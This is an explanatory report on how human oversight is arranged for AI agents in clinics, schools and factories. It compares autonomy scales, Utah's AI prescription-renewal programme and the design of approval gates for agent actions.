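# Human oversight and the limits on AI agents in health care, education and manufacturing

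## What an agentic workflow is and where people stand in it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its actions as it goes and using tools such as databases, ordering systems or machine controls. An agentic workflow is a sequence of work steps, at least some of which an agent decides or carries out. Clinics, schools and factories have begun to run such workflows, and each must settle which decisions the software may make and at which steps a doctor, teacher or operator takes part.

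The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a system trained to produce text, which has no effect in a pharmacy or a factory until software or a person acts on it. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes how the model writes a request in a set format, such as a query to a patient database. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and connections, runs the query and can return the result to the model for its next request. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. It defines the "action space" as everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions. Because the surrounding software carries out the requests, people can use that software to restrict an agent, whatever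 the model writes.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Weber uses the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would include most chatbots. Users can be confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

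Agentic workflows also differ in how much of the order of steps designers fix in advance. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) separates workflows in which designers fix the order and the model fills in some of the steps from systems in which the model chooses each next step. It reports that most of the company deployments observed had a fixed order. A hospital can chart a fixed-order workflow in full before using it with patients and mark where a person must check it, but it has no such chart when the model chooses the order.

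A repeat prescription shows how an agent differs from older software. A fixed script follows the same steps to send out every renewal that falls due, and breaks when someone redesigns the form it fills in. A chatbot answers a patient's question about the drug and leaves the patient to act on the answer. A decision-support tool warns the doctor that two drugs interact, and the doctor decides what to do. An agent can ask the patient about side effects, look up the current dose, conclude that the renewal is in order and send it to the pharmacy.

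Supervising an agent is different from supervising a chatbot. A chatbot produces one answer, which its user can read and question. An agent's result may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model outputs that the user never sees (Kantor, 2026, *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*), and an early mistake can carry through every later step. A physician who reads only the final renewal request has therefore not checked whether the agent asked the right questions earlier.

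Weber found a similar divide in an illustrative survey of 22 systems. Software sold as a "copilot" typically carries out single steps, and the user confirms or corrects the results, whereas software sold as an "agent" plans and executes several steps, and the user sees the outcome. Siemens's industrial copilots combine features of both. The company says that users choose which tasks to hand over and that the agents then plan and execute them independently. Weber relied mostly on vendors' descriptions, so the survey is better evidence of what firms offer than of how much control users have on the factory floor.

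Advice can also become a decision without any change to the software. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the grade. The EDPS recommends that when staff rely this heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should treat the tool as if it were deciding by itself.

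### Three illustrations

The workflows below are illustrations. The prescription workflow follows the terms of a real programme, while the school and factory workflows are invented and simpler than real ones.

The first example is prescription renewal. Utah lets Doctronic, a company with an online health assistant, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

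1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads it and queries Surescripts, a prescription-records network, for anything more recent. Nobody has yet done anything that would need undoing.
2. The agent asks the patient whether the drug still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Much of the information at this step comes from the patient, who can correct an answer or ask for a physician.
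3. The agent decides. If the case fits clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician, who decides instead.
4. The agent sends the approved renewal to the pharmacy. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews the renewal before it goes, and so can still stop it.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, dispenses the drug or refers the case to a Doctronic physician. A physician can later change the treatment, but no one can take back the doses already swallowed, and the agreement contains no procedure for recalling a renewal.

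Illustration 2: feedback on a mathematics answer. A pupil adds one half and one third and writes two fifths.

1. The pupil types the answer and the working into a tutoring program. The agent collects them, together with the pupil's earlier exercises.
2. The agent decides what went wrong (the pupil added the tops and the bottoms of the fractions separately) and chooses a hint. It can still discard the hint at no cost.
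3. The agent sends the hint and the pupil reads it at once. Under a stricter arrangement the hint waits as a draft until a teacher sends, edits or deletes it.
4. That evening the teacher reads through the day's exchanges and finds a hint that was wrong. The teacher decides whether it matters and corrects it in the next lesson, by which time the pupil may have practised the wrong method twenty times.

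Illustration 3: a fault on a production line. A motor bearing on a bottling line is running hot.

1. The agent gathers temperature and vibration readings from the sensors and looks up the motor's maintenance history.
2. The agent decides that the bearing is wearing out and that a slower line would last until the night shift.
3. The agent writes a lower speed into the line's controller, within a range that the plant's engineers fixed beforehand. The operator sees the change on a screen and can restore the old speed, or stop the line, within seconds.
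4. The agent drafts a work order for a new bearing. The maintenance supervisor decides whether to issue it, technicians do the work, and the supervisor can cancel the order until they take the motor apart.
5. If the temperature passes a fixed limit, a separate safety circuit cuts the power without waiting for the agent or the operator. Staff can restart the line after an inspection, though they cannot recover the spoiled bottles.

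### The positions a person can hold

A human is in the loop when a person must decide on each case before the action takes effect. Examples are the physician who reads each of Doctronic's first 250 renewals and the supervisor who issues the work order. A human is on the loop when the agent acts without case-by-case consent while a person watches and can intervene, as the operator does at the bottling line. In review after the act, a person checks all or a sample of the agent's actions once they have taken effect, as the teacher does in the evening. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a tenth of the decision logs as an example of a sample, which should include both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

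People also set rules before any case arises, as the engineers did when they fixed the range of speeds. In Utah, the rules include a list of permitted drugs, and Doctronic may not use its AI to renew any drug that is not on it. Whoever wrote the list never meets the patient but has already determined much of what can go wrong.

Most real workflows mix these positions, and the mix can change over time. Once Doctronic has processed 250 patients, physicians review the renewals of the next 1,000 after the pharmacy has received them. A workflow can also put a person in the loop for only some cases. Weber describes business software that stops for a human check either on every run or only when it flags a decision as critical or its confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold, the software selects the cases that a person sees, so no one checks the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

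Much of the literature uses "human in the loop" for nearly all of this. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies the term to any design that brings human oversight or collaboration into automated decisions "at strategic points". *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) applies it to a coordinator who directs whole workflows and leaves the individual tasks to the agents. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for processes that the AI drives and people step into selectively, and uses "AI in the loop" for processes in which people decide and the software informs them. A vendor can truthfully promise a hospital a human in the loop in any of these senses, though in several of them no one looks at a given patient's case before the agent acts on it. An outsider can at least check the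 promise under the narrow definition, which requires a person's consent to each case beforehand.

Even a person who is in the loop in the narrow sense may have no effect on the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority cites EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape this restriction by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A physician who clicks "approve" on every renewal would have a formal role in the loop but no real influence on the decisions.

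### Why the sectors differ

The three illustrations differ greatly in how far a person can undo an error and how long they have to do it. An operator on the bottling line can reverse a change of speed in seconds, but a jammed machine can injure someone faster than a person can read a message. Requiring a person to approve each adjustment would not help in such a case, so factories rely on preset limits and on equipment that stops the machine automatically. The teacher has until the next lesson to correct a poor hint, which seldom does lasting damage by itself. The harm comes when poor hints are repeated across many lessons or pupils, and someone who reads a sample afterwards is more likely to notice this than someone who approves one hint at a time.

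Prescriptions fall between the two, and patients can be harmed either by a renewal without review or by a delay. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic programme in April 2026, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Medical Economics (2026), a trade magazine, quotes the opposite concern, that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Requiring a physician to approve each renewal reduces the danger the board described, but it also lengthens the wait where physicians are scarce.

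The people harmed by software rarely chose it. Patients in Utah must at least consent to the programme and can ask for a physician at any point. A pupil is usually a minor who uses whatever the school has bought and may be unable to tell a wrong hint from a right one. A wrong grade is more serious than a wrong hint and harder to put right. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school-leaving grades with an algorithm based on schools' past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm was not an agent, but the EDPS draws a lesson from the case about the position of overseers, because Ofqual had set up an external advisory group without giving it the power to change how the algorithm was applied. On a production line, the worker beside the machine bears the physical risk but can usually reach a stop button.

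The sectors also differ in law. The licensing board holds that refills are reserved for licensed practitioners, and the Utah agreement indirectly supports this. Before Doctronic's AI could authorise renewals at all, the state's licensing division had to promise not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct for that one use. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the arrangement as narrow, because the AI starts no new prescriptions and changes no treatment plans, and a physician must still evaluate each patient at regular intervals. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, a physician was still reviewing every decision at the time of the dispute. Many countries also license teachers, but the licence covers the job, and no law reserves the wording of a hint for teachers in the way that prescribing law reserves prescriptions for practitioners. In factories,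 the employer and the manufacturer are generally responsible for keeping machinery safe, so a plant can often let software make a speed adjustment without asking whether a particular professional was required to make it.

A widely shared rule of thumb is to match the strength of oversight to the risk. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, suggest that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions on diagnosis or treatment, and decisions that a system can execute itself, need stronger control points beforehand. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle cases where people disagree about the risk. In its proposal, Doctronic treats a prescription renewal as paperwork and calls it routine and lower-risk, while the board, in its letter, treats it as a clinical decision. How the renewal is classified largely determines the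 physician's position in the workflow.

Oversight from any position also takes time. The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations cap the number of cases a reviewer handles in a shift, keep reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and let them halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. A clinic that follows this advice loses some of the staff time it bought the agent to save. The checklist also warns against putting a weak system into service and relying on people to catch its mistakes, because a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use. Ardic (2026), who reviewed the research on clinical agents, found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective evaluations in routine care. A workflow diagram that includes a doctor is therefore weak evidence that the doctor controls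 the agent. For each position in each sector, the question is whether the person there actually limits what the agent does, how much delay and staff time this involves, and how many errors still get through.

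## Levels of autonomy: who decides and who acts

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recounts that designers can automate each function to a different degree, and that the 2000 model gives each one its own ten levels. The Utah prescription agent shows why the split is useful. As long as a physician reads every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, the agent gathers the information, analyses it and proposes a decision, but it cannot act alone. When physicians move to reviewing renewals afterwards, deciding and acting pass to the software, while the gathering and analysis do not change.

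Scales of this kind began with the remote operation of undersea equipment. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for people doing this work, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine acts without telling anyone. For AI agents, the step that matters most is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the machine carries out its recommended action if the user approves, while at level 6 the user has a set time to veto it, according to *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*. If the user does nothing, the machine therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

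### The current scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role the user plays. An operator (L1) plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant (L3) gives advice and asks for changes while the agent leads. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires sign-off. An observer (L5) can read the logs but has no control except an emergency off switch.

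The user, on this definition, is whoever makes the initial request, which works well for an office assistant but badly in a clinic. The user of Utah's prescription agent is the patient who asks for a renewal, so the scale leaves out the physician who reviews the request. In a classroom, a pupil who works through hints from a tutoring program is its collaborator, while the teacher who reads the exchanges that evening is closer to an observer. Anyone who applies the scale in a school therefore has to specify whether they are rating the pupil's role or the teacher's.

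Feng and colleagues recommend the two lowest levels of autonomy where users are building a skill. People learn a language, for example, by practising it rather than by having software translate everything. A more autonomous tutor can therefore be worse for a pupil even if it never makes a mistake.

For clinical software, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a gradient from A0 to A4. Software at A0 supplies information and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action that it can execute once a person confirms it. At A3 it acts within set bounds without asking about each case, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. Two boundaries carry most of the weight:

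- Between A1 and A2, the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute. Before it releases one, a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case.
- Between A2 and A3, that authorisation falls away. The software can act although nobody has consented to the individual case at the time.

A human also stops being in the loop, in the narrow sense, at the boundary between A2 and A3. Liu and Liu grade each pairing of a task with an action in the workflow where a hospital uses it, not the product as a whole. Doctronic's renewals would therefore move from A2 to A3 once physicians review them only afterwards, even if the software stays the same.

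Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) wrote the scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* for ExxonMobil, the oil and chemicals company that employs them. It grades how much autonomy an organisation permits. At "hands on", a person calls the agent for a single task. At "instructions on", the agent advises and people do the work. At "eyes on", the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. At "mind on", people set the goals and limits but do not watch the steps, and at "mind off", they set only policies. The company's formal labels, A1 to A5, do not match the clinical ones, so these nicknames are less likely to cause confusion. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the three lowest levels.

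A fourth scheme, from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), uses two scales. It keeps Feng's five roles as a measure of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. The lowest level covers a model that only reasons about the text it receives. The next four cover, in ascending order, agents that can use safe internal tools, read outside sources, write drafts or other records that people can easily undo, and make final submissions or payments. Safin and Balta insist that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, regardless of who approves it.

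| Scale | What it grades | Levels, lowest to highest | Where consent to each case ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan's ten levels | How much of the decision the user keeps | From 1 (user does everything) to 10 (machine acts without informing anyone) | Between 5 and 6 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | Approvers consent only to some actions, observers to none |
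| Liu and Liu | Authority to carry out a clinical action | Information, advice, confirmed execution, bounded delegation, adaptive management | Between A2 and A3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Autonomy the organisation permits | Hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on, mind off | Partway through "eyes on" |
| Safin and Balta (agency) | What the agent can reach and change | Model only, internal tools, read-only access, reversible writes, committed writes | Not graded here; the separate autonomy scale covers it |

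### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice by its designer, so they reject reading any of these scales as a record of technical progress. A designer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult its user before every step. Even a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

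Zheng and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. Reviewers first grade the agent's capability from C1, a tool such as an image classifier that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. This grade determines the highest level of autonomy they can permit. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who would be accountable. If even "hands on", the last level they consider, is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues compare this with ordinary employment, where someone may be fully able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. ExxonMobil applied the procedure to a data engineering agent, which scored high on capability but received a lower permitted level. This shows the procedure working in an office but does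 not test it on plant controls.

The ceiling fits simple machines poorly. An ordinary controller that keeps a tank at a fixed temperature cannot plan or reason, so it would be C1 at best. The company's table limits C1 systems to "hands on", where an agent acts only when a person calls it, but the controller acts all day without anyone calling it. Zheng and colleagues write elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which seems the better rule for factories.

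Evidence of competence may also be the wrong thing to rely on when an error can injure someone immediately. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), by the same two researchers as the clinical gradient, considers machines that touch patients, such as one that turns a patient in bed. It treats competence as necessary but limits what a machine may do according to whether its failures are recoverable. Staff must be able to detect and interrupt a failure and to reverse the harm or compensate for it clinically, and the worst consequences must stay within bounds. If a machine fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict it more tightly, have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it, however good its record. The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say that it still needs empirical validation.

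The American Medical Association puts more weight on performance. Under the non-binding framework it released in October 2026, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The association still asks providers to define separately what the AI may do and under what conditions. Liu and Liu write that greater autonomy is optional, and that advice or confirmed execution may remain the right level permanently.

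Autonomy is hard to measure separately from capability. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a person until it reaches a pass mark. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. But an agent may need help because its designers made it ask, or because it isn't capable enough to finish the tasks alone. The pass mark alone doesn't show which reason applies, and a hospital would want to know before buying the agent.

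### Four hard cases

The cases below are illustrative, and some scales are used outside the sector they were written for. For Safin and Balta, the table gives the autonomy level first, then the agency level.

| Case | Liu and Liu | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted order, signed with one click | A2, if the physician has read it | Operator or approver | Eyes on | L4; agency L4 as a draft, L5 once sent |
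| Agent that orders a work list | A1 for the diagnosis, A3 for the ordering | Close to observer | Instructions on or eyes on | L5; agency L4 |
| Controller within a narrow band | A3 | Between approver and observer | Eyes on or mind on | L5; agency L4 or L5 |
| Mark that stands unless overridden | A3 | Between approver and observer | Eyes on | L5; agency L4, then L5 |

Some hospital software already fills in sets of orders from a patient's record. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a product from Epic, which makes electronic health records. Suppose that an agent drafts an order for an antibiotic and a physician signs it with one click. Baydili and colleagues treat drafting orders for approval and placing them autonomously as different levels of agency, and so does the clinical gradient, which puts the signed draft at A2. On Feng's scale, the same click can fall at either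 of two levels, depending on what the agent did before it. If the physician ran the consultation and the agent only suggested the order, the physician is an operator, at the bottom of the scale. If the agent reviewed the record, chose the drug and stopped only for the signature, the physician is an approver, one level from the top.

A2 also requires informed authorisation, but a click does not prove that the physician read anything. Utah may soon attach legal consequences to whether a clinician's review is meaningful. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted by the state's AI office in November 2026, that sorts clinical AI into three classes. "Assistive" systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. "Directive" systems act under an approved protocol before a provider reviews the action.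 "Integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Under the draft, a review is not meaningful if the clinician has too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one at hand. A hospital could therefore move a drafting tool out of the assistive class by giving its physicians too many drafts to sign. Whether physicians in that position catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

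An agent sorts a radiologist's work list of scans and puts suspected strokes at the top. It makes no diagnosis and orders no treatment, so by the usual test it has almost no formal authority. Liu and Liu, however, grade each action separately. On their scale, the agent contributes at most advice (A1) to the diagnosis, but reordering the list is a delegated action (A3) because nobody authorises each change. On the ExxonMobil scale, the agent is "instructions on" if it suggests an order and "eyes on" if it rewrites the queue itself. Safin and Balta would class the change as reversible, since the radiologist can open the scans in any order. But if the agent misses a stroke and leaves that scan at the bottom for two hours, correcting the order cannot undo the patient's wait.

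In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished, without prompting, between AI that supports a decision and AI that organises their work. One physician said of the second kind that "behind the scenes, it would organize the entire workflow". The interviewees were describing what they expected, and the study did not measure how a sorted list changes care.

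Liu and Liu's term "bounded delegated action" describes the agent that controls the bottling line's speed well, although they wrote it for clinics. Feng's scale has no level that fits this agent. The operator isn't an approver, because the agent changes the speed without the operator's approval. The operator isn't an observer either, because Feng's observer can only switch the agent off, while the operator can also reverse its changes. Safin and Balta quietly fix this in their adaptation of the scale by letting the observer intervene.

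On the ExxonMobil scale, the controller's level depends on the equipment it controls. At "eyes on", an agent may act without approval if people can reverse the action or if some other mechanism limits the harm. Slowing a bottling line easily meets this condition. Zheng and colleagues state that control commands for an industrial chemical process are not reversible, so an agent that adjusts a reactor would need protective mechanisms to stay at "eyes on" and would otherwise count as "mind on". The width of the permitted range should also matter, but the agency scale is too coarse to reflect it. The scale separates reversible changes from committed ones regardless of size, so a change of half a degree and a change of fifty could receive the same level.

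An agent marks 120 essays on Friday, and the marks go to pupils on Monday unless the teacher changes them. This is Sheridan's level 6, in which a person has a limited time to veto the action. If the teacher is ill that weekend, all 120 marks go out unread, though the school might well describe the teacher as approving them. The arrangement would be A3 on the clinical gradient, on the other side of a boundary from the drafted order. Both are "eyes on" on the ExxonMobil scale, where reversibility can substitute for approval. Under Safin and Balta's scheme, the mark begins as an editable record and becomes a final one when the deadline passes, without the teacher doing anything.

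The most consequential disagreement among the scales is between Zheng and colleagues, who ask whether people can undo a mistake, and Liu and Liu, who ask whether anyone agreed to the action. Being able to correct a mistake is probably enough for a practice exercise, but Liu and Liu's question is better for a mark that decides a university place, since a pupil may lose the place before anyone looks at the essay. Utah's draft is similar for medicine. It does not count review as meaningful if an output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. The draft would not apply to schools, but a school that promises human marking could hold itself to the same test.

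### Objections to a single ladder

One objection to autonomy levels is that a system has no single level to report. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* accepts that autonomy may vary within one system, and that a highly capable system can have little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each action. The level can also change from one patient to the next. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose software that acts autonomously on cases that meet set criteria and only advises on the rest.

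A level of autonomy also leaves out how broad the task is. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, use three levels for medical agents and find that no current system fully reaches the top one. At that level, an agent runs a whole clinical workflow, such as everything from checking a scan's quality to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions. Renewing a prescription for a listed drug, as in the later stages of the Utah programme, is a far smaller job but fits the same description, so a patient would learn very little from hearing both called "fully autonomous".

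Higher autonomy does not always mean higher risk, although the *TrustX* framework ties stricter governance to higher autonomy. The dentistry framework treats clinical risk as partly independent of autonomy, because risk also depends on how invasive a procedure is, how vulnerable the patient is and whether the dentist can reverse the result. Safin and Balta compare two designs. The first is a highly autonomous agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries, but cannot alter official records. The second can update databases and send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. They consider both workable in regulated settings, and have doubts only about agents that combine high autonomy with the power to make final changes. Their chart of these trade-offs is a sketch and is not based on measurements.

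The objection about influence is more serious, because adding levels does not answer it. A scale based on who may act gives a low grade to software that only advises, even when people nearly always follow the advice, as Durham's police officers often did with their risk tool. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that advice can degrade human decisions but place it one level from the bottom. Liu and Liu address the problem better by describing an agent's influence over a decision separately from its authority to execute one. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* adds accountability as a third separate element, and warns that a required signature documents a checkpoint without showing that the signer had real authority. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes replacing the single label for clinical robots with a report of four things: what the robot can sense and do,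 what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues for systems that are high in both automation and human control, of which the bottling line is a modest example. He rejects the assumption, built into the older scales, that more automation must mean less human control.

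Defenders of levels can concede nearly all of this and still want levels to record permissions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes an "automation scope of practice", named after the rules that state what a nurse or a pharmacist may do. A hospital first divides a workflow into tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medicines. It gives each task a provisional tier based on the clinical risk, the time pressure, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. It then checks for warning signs that call for closer review, such as severe or irreversible harm. Finally, it names who may act on the output, who must supervise and when a second review is needed. The most dangerous tasks go in a tier that the hospital may not delegate at all.

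*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide written for cybersecurity teams, does something similar in a single table. Each workflow has a row, in which the team sets the agent's autonomy separately for reading data, sending email or deleting records. The row also names the person who answers for the agent, lists the events that require the team to review the decision, and has an expiry date. A row for the bottling line might let the agent read sensors and draft work orders freely but forbid it to issue them, and let it change the speed within the engineers' range only while an operator is on shift. The expiry date matters because agents change. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy, and would require a new certificate whenever the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new setting.

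Utah's draft would make part of this compulsory. According to Nonalgorithmic, a hospital would have to state in writing, for every AI tool, which version is running, its class, which patients it serves, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. The state's AI office calls the text "not set in stone". Even a written permission would restrict the software only if a control outside the agent enforced it.

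Levels used this way are useful only to the extent that reviewers agree on how to assign them. Liu and Liu say that independent evaluators still need to test whether different reviewers assign the same system the same level, and how much work the grading creates. Until then, one hospital could record a list-sorting agent as A1 and another could record the same agent as A3, and both could defend their decisions.

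## Approval before the agent acts

An approval gate stops a workflow until a person accepts, edits or rejects what the agent proposes. It puts a human in the loop in the narrow sense, as when Utah had a physician read the first 250 renewals before they reached the pharmacy. A gate is easy to explain to a patient or a parent, but it is slow because each case waits for the reviewer. How much it protects anyone depends on details that a workflow diagram rarely shows.

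### What happens at a gate

Designers first decide how much a person approves at once: a draft, a plan, a single action or a batch. Suppose a clinic's agent plans to order a blood test, book a follow-up visit and raise a dose if the result is normal. A doctor who approves the whole plan agrees to the higher dose before seeing the result. If the agent asks before each action, the doctor sees the result first but has to stop three times. A batch needs only one decision, so a teacher might approve practice exercises for thirty pupils this way. The teacher could easily overlook an exercise at the wrong level, but that would waste only a few minutes of a pupil's time. Batch approval is a poor way to handle thirty prescriptions, because an overlooked error could harm a patient.

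The reviewer also needs to see the evidence, because an agent's conclusion can sound plausible without following from what the patient said. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen for physicians who check consultations held by an AI system. Ten outpatient physicians helped design it in hour-long interviews. It shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the full transcript on the left, the AI's clinical note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. A physician who doubts a line in the note can check it against the transcript.

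On this screen the physician can edit the note and the message, then either release the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Physicians who had used it told the researchers they wanted more flexible ways to send a patient to a higher level of care, and a way to contact the patient directly. An approval step with few options can push reviewers towards approval, because a reviewer who needs one more fact from the patient must either release a doubtful message or start a new consultation.

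Approval also needs a time limit. The narrowest kind covers one action exactly as specified and lapses if the agent changes anything. A broader kind lets the agent work through a whole session without asking again. Clinics have good reason to keep approval narrow, because a prescription renewal that a physician approves in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon if a kidney test comes back in between. The approval should therefore lapse when the patient's record changes.

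Finally, the workflow keeps a record. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, recommend that clinics keep the AI's draft, the reviewer's edits and the final version. The online tutoring platform in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) similarly logged each draft, the tutor's decision and the message the pupil received. If a clinic stores only the final version, nobody can later tell a reviewer who corrects mistakes from one who approves everything. The time spent on each case would also hint at whether the reviewer read the draft.

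### Where the gate belongs

Approval at the end of a workflow cannot prevent anything the agent has already done. Suppose a prescription agent sends a renewal to the pharmacy, notifies the patient, updates the record and then asks a physician to approve a summary. The physician can reject the summary, but the patient may already have taken the first tablet. If the agent requests approval before it contacts the pharmacy, the physician can still prevent the dose and spends the same time reading. Earlier steps, such as looking up the patient's medicines, do not need approval for safety because they change nothing.

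The consequences of an action matter as well as whether it can be reversed. Anyone could have moved the stroke scan up the work list, but leaving it at the bottom could still have harmed the patient. Miura and colleagues therefore sort the output of generative AI in primary care by the harm an error could do, and assign a reviewer to each category. They give much of the first review to advanced practice nurses, including nurse practitioners and clinical nurse specialists.

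| AI output | Risk if wrong | Who reviews it | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and instructions for patients | Low to moderate | Nurse | No message goes out without a documented human review |
| Drafts of visit notes | Moderate | Nurse, then physician | The draft joins the legal record only when a person signs it |
| Low-risk triage under a protocol | Moderate to high | Nurse | The nurse may act only within the protocol |
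| Suggested diagnoses and tests | High | Physician, with the nurse's support | The AI only advises |
| Suggested changes to medicines | Very high | Physician or pharmacist | No change without an authorised prescriber |
| Orders, prescriptions and referrals | Very high | Physician only | The AI cannot place an order |

The nurse checks each message to a patient against the chart, removes invented details, puts it into plain language, adds warning signs to watch for and makes sure it does not accidentally change the treatment plan. If the message implies a new diagnosis, it goes to a physician. Miura and colleagues offer this scheme as an opinion, without a trial, and acknowledge that it could simply move unpaid checking from doctors to nurses.

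Their rule for messages is stricter than those of some existing services. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant from the health company Alan, for which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This is closer to being on the loop, at least while the patient has a reply that no doctor has rated. K Health, another online clinic, lets its chatbot take the patient's history and suggest diagnoses and treatments without prior approval, but a physician must review the case before the step that could do the most harm, issuing a prescription.

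### A physician's gate: guardrailed AMIE

Google's researchers built a similar arrangement around AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues tested a "guardrailed" version, which takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, such as naming a likely diagnosis or recommending a test, drug or change of habits.

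1. AMIE asks about the complaint, the patient's past illnesses, family history and medicines until it can form a list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to tell those diagnoses apart, without disclosing them.
3. It summarises what it has heard, lets the patient correct the summary and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. It writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
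5. A physician reads the material, edits it and decides whether to release the message.

During the first three steps, a second AI component checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and, if necessary, rewrites it up to three times. The researchers added this check because a patient who is worried about cancer will often ask about it directly, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. The physician doesn't need to be present during these steps and can review the case later.

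In the study, trained actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to a primary care physician early in their career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

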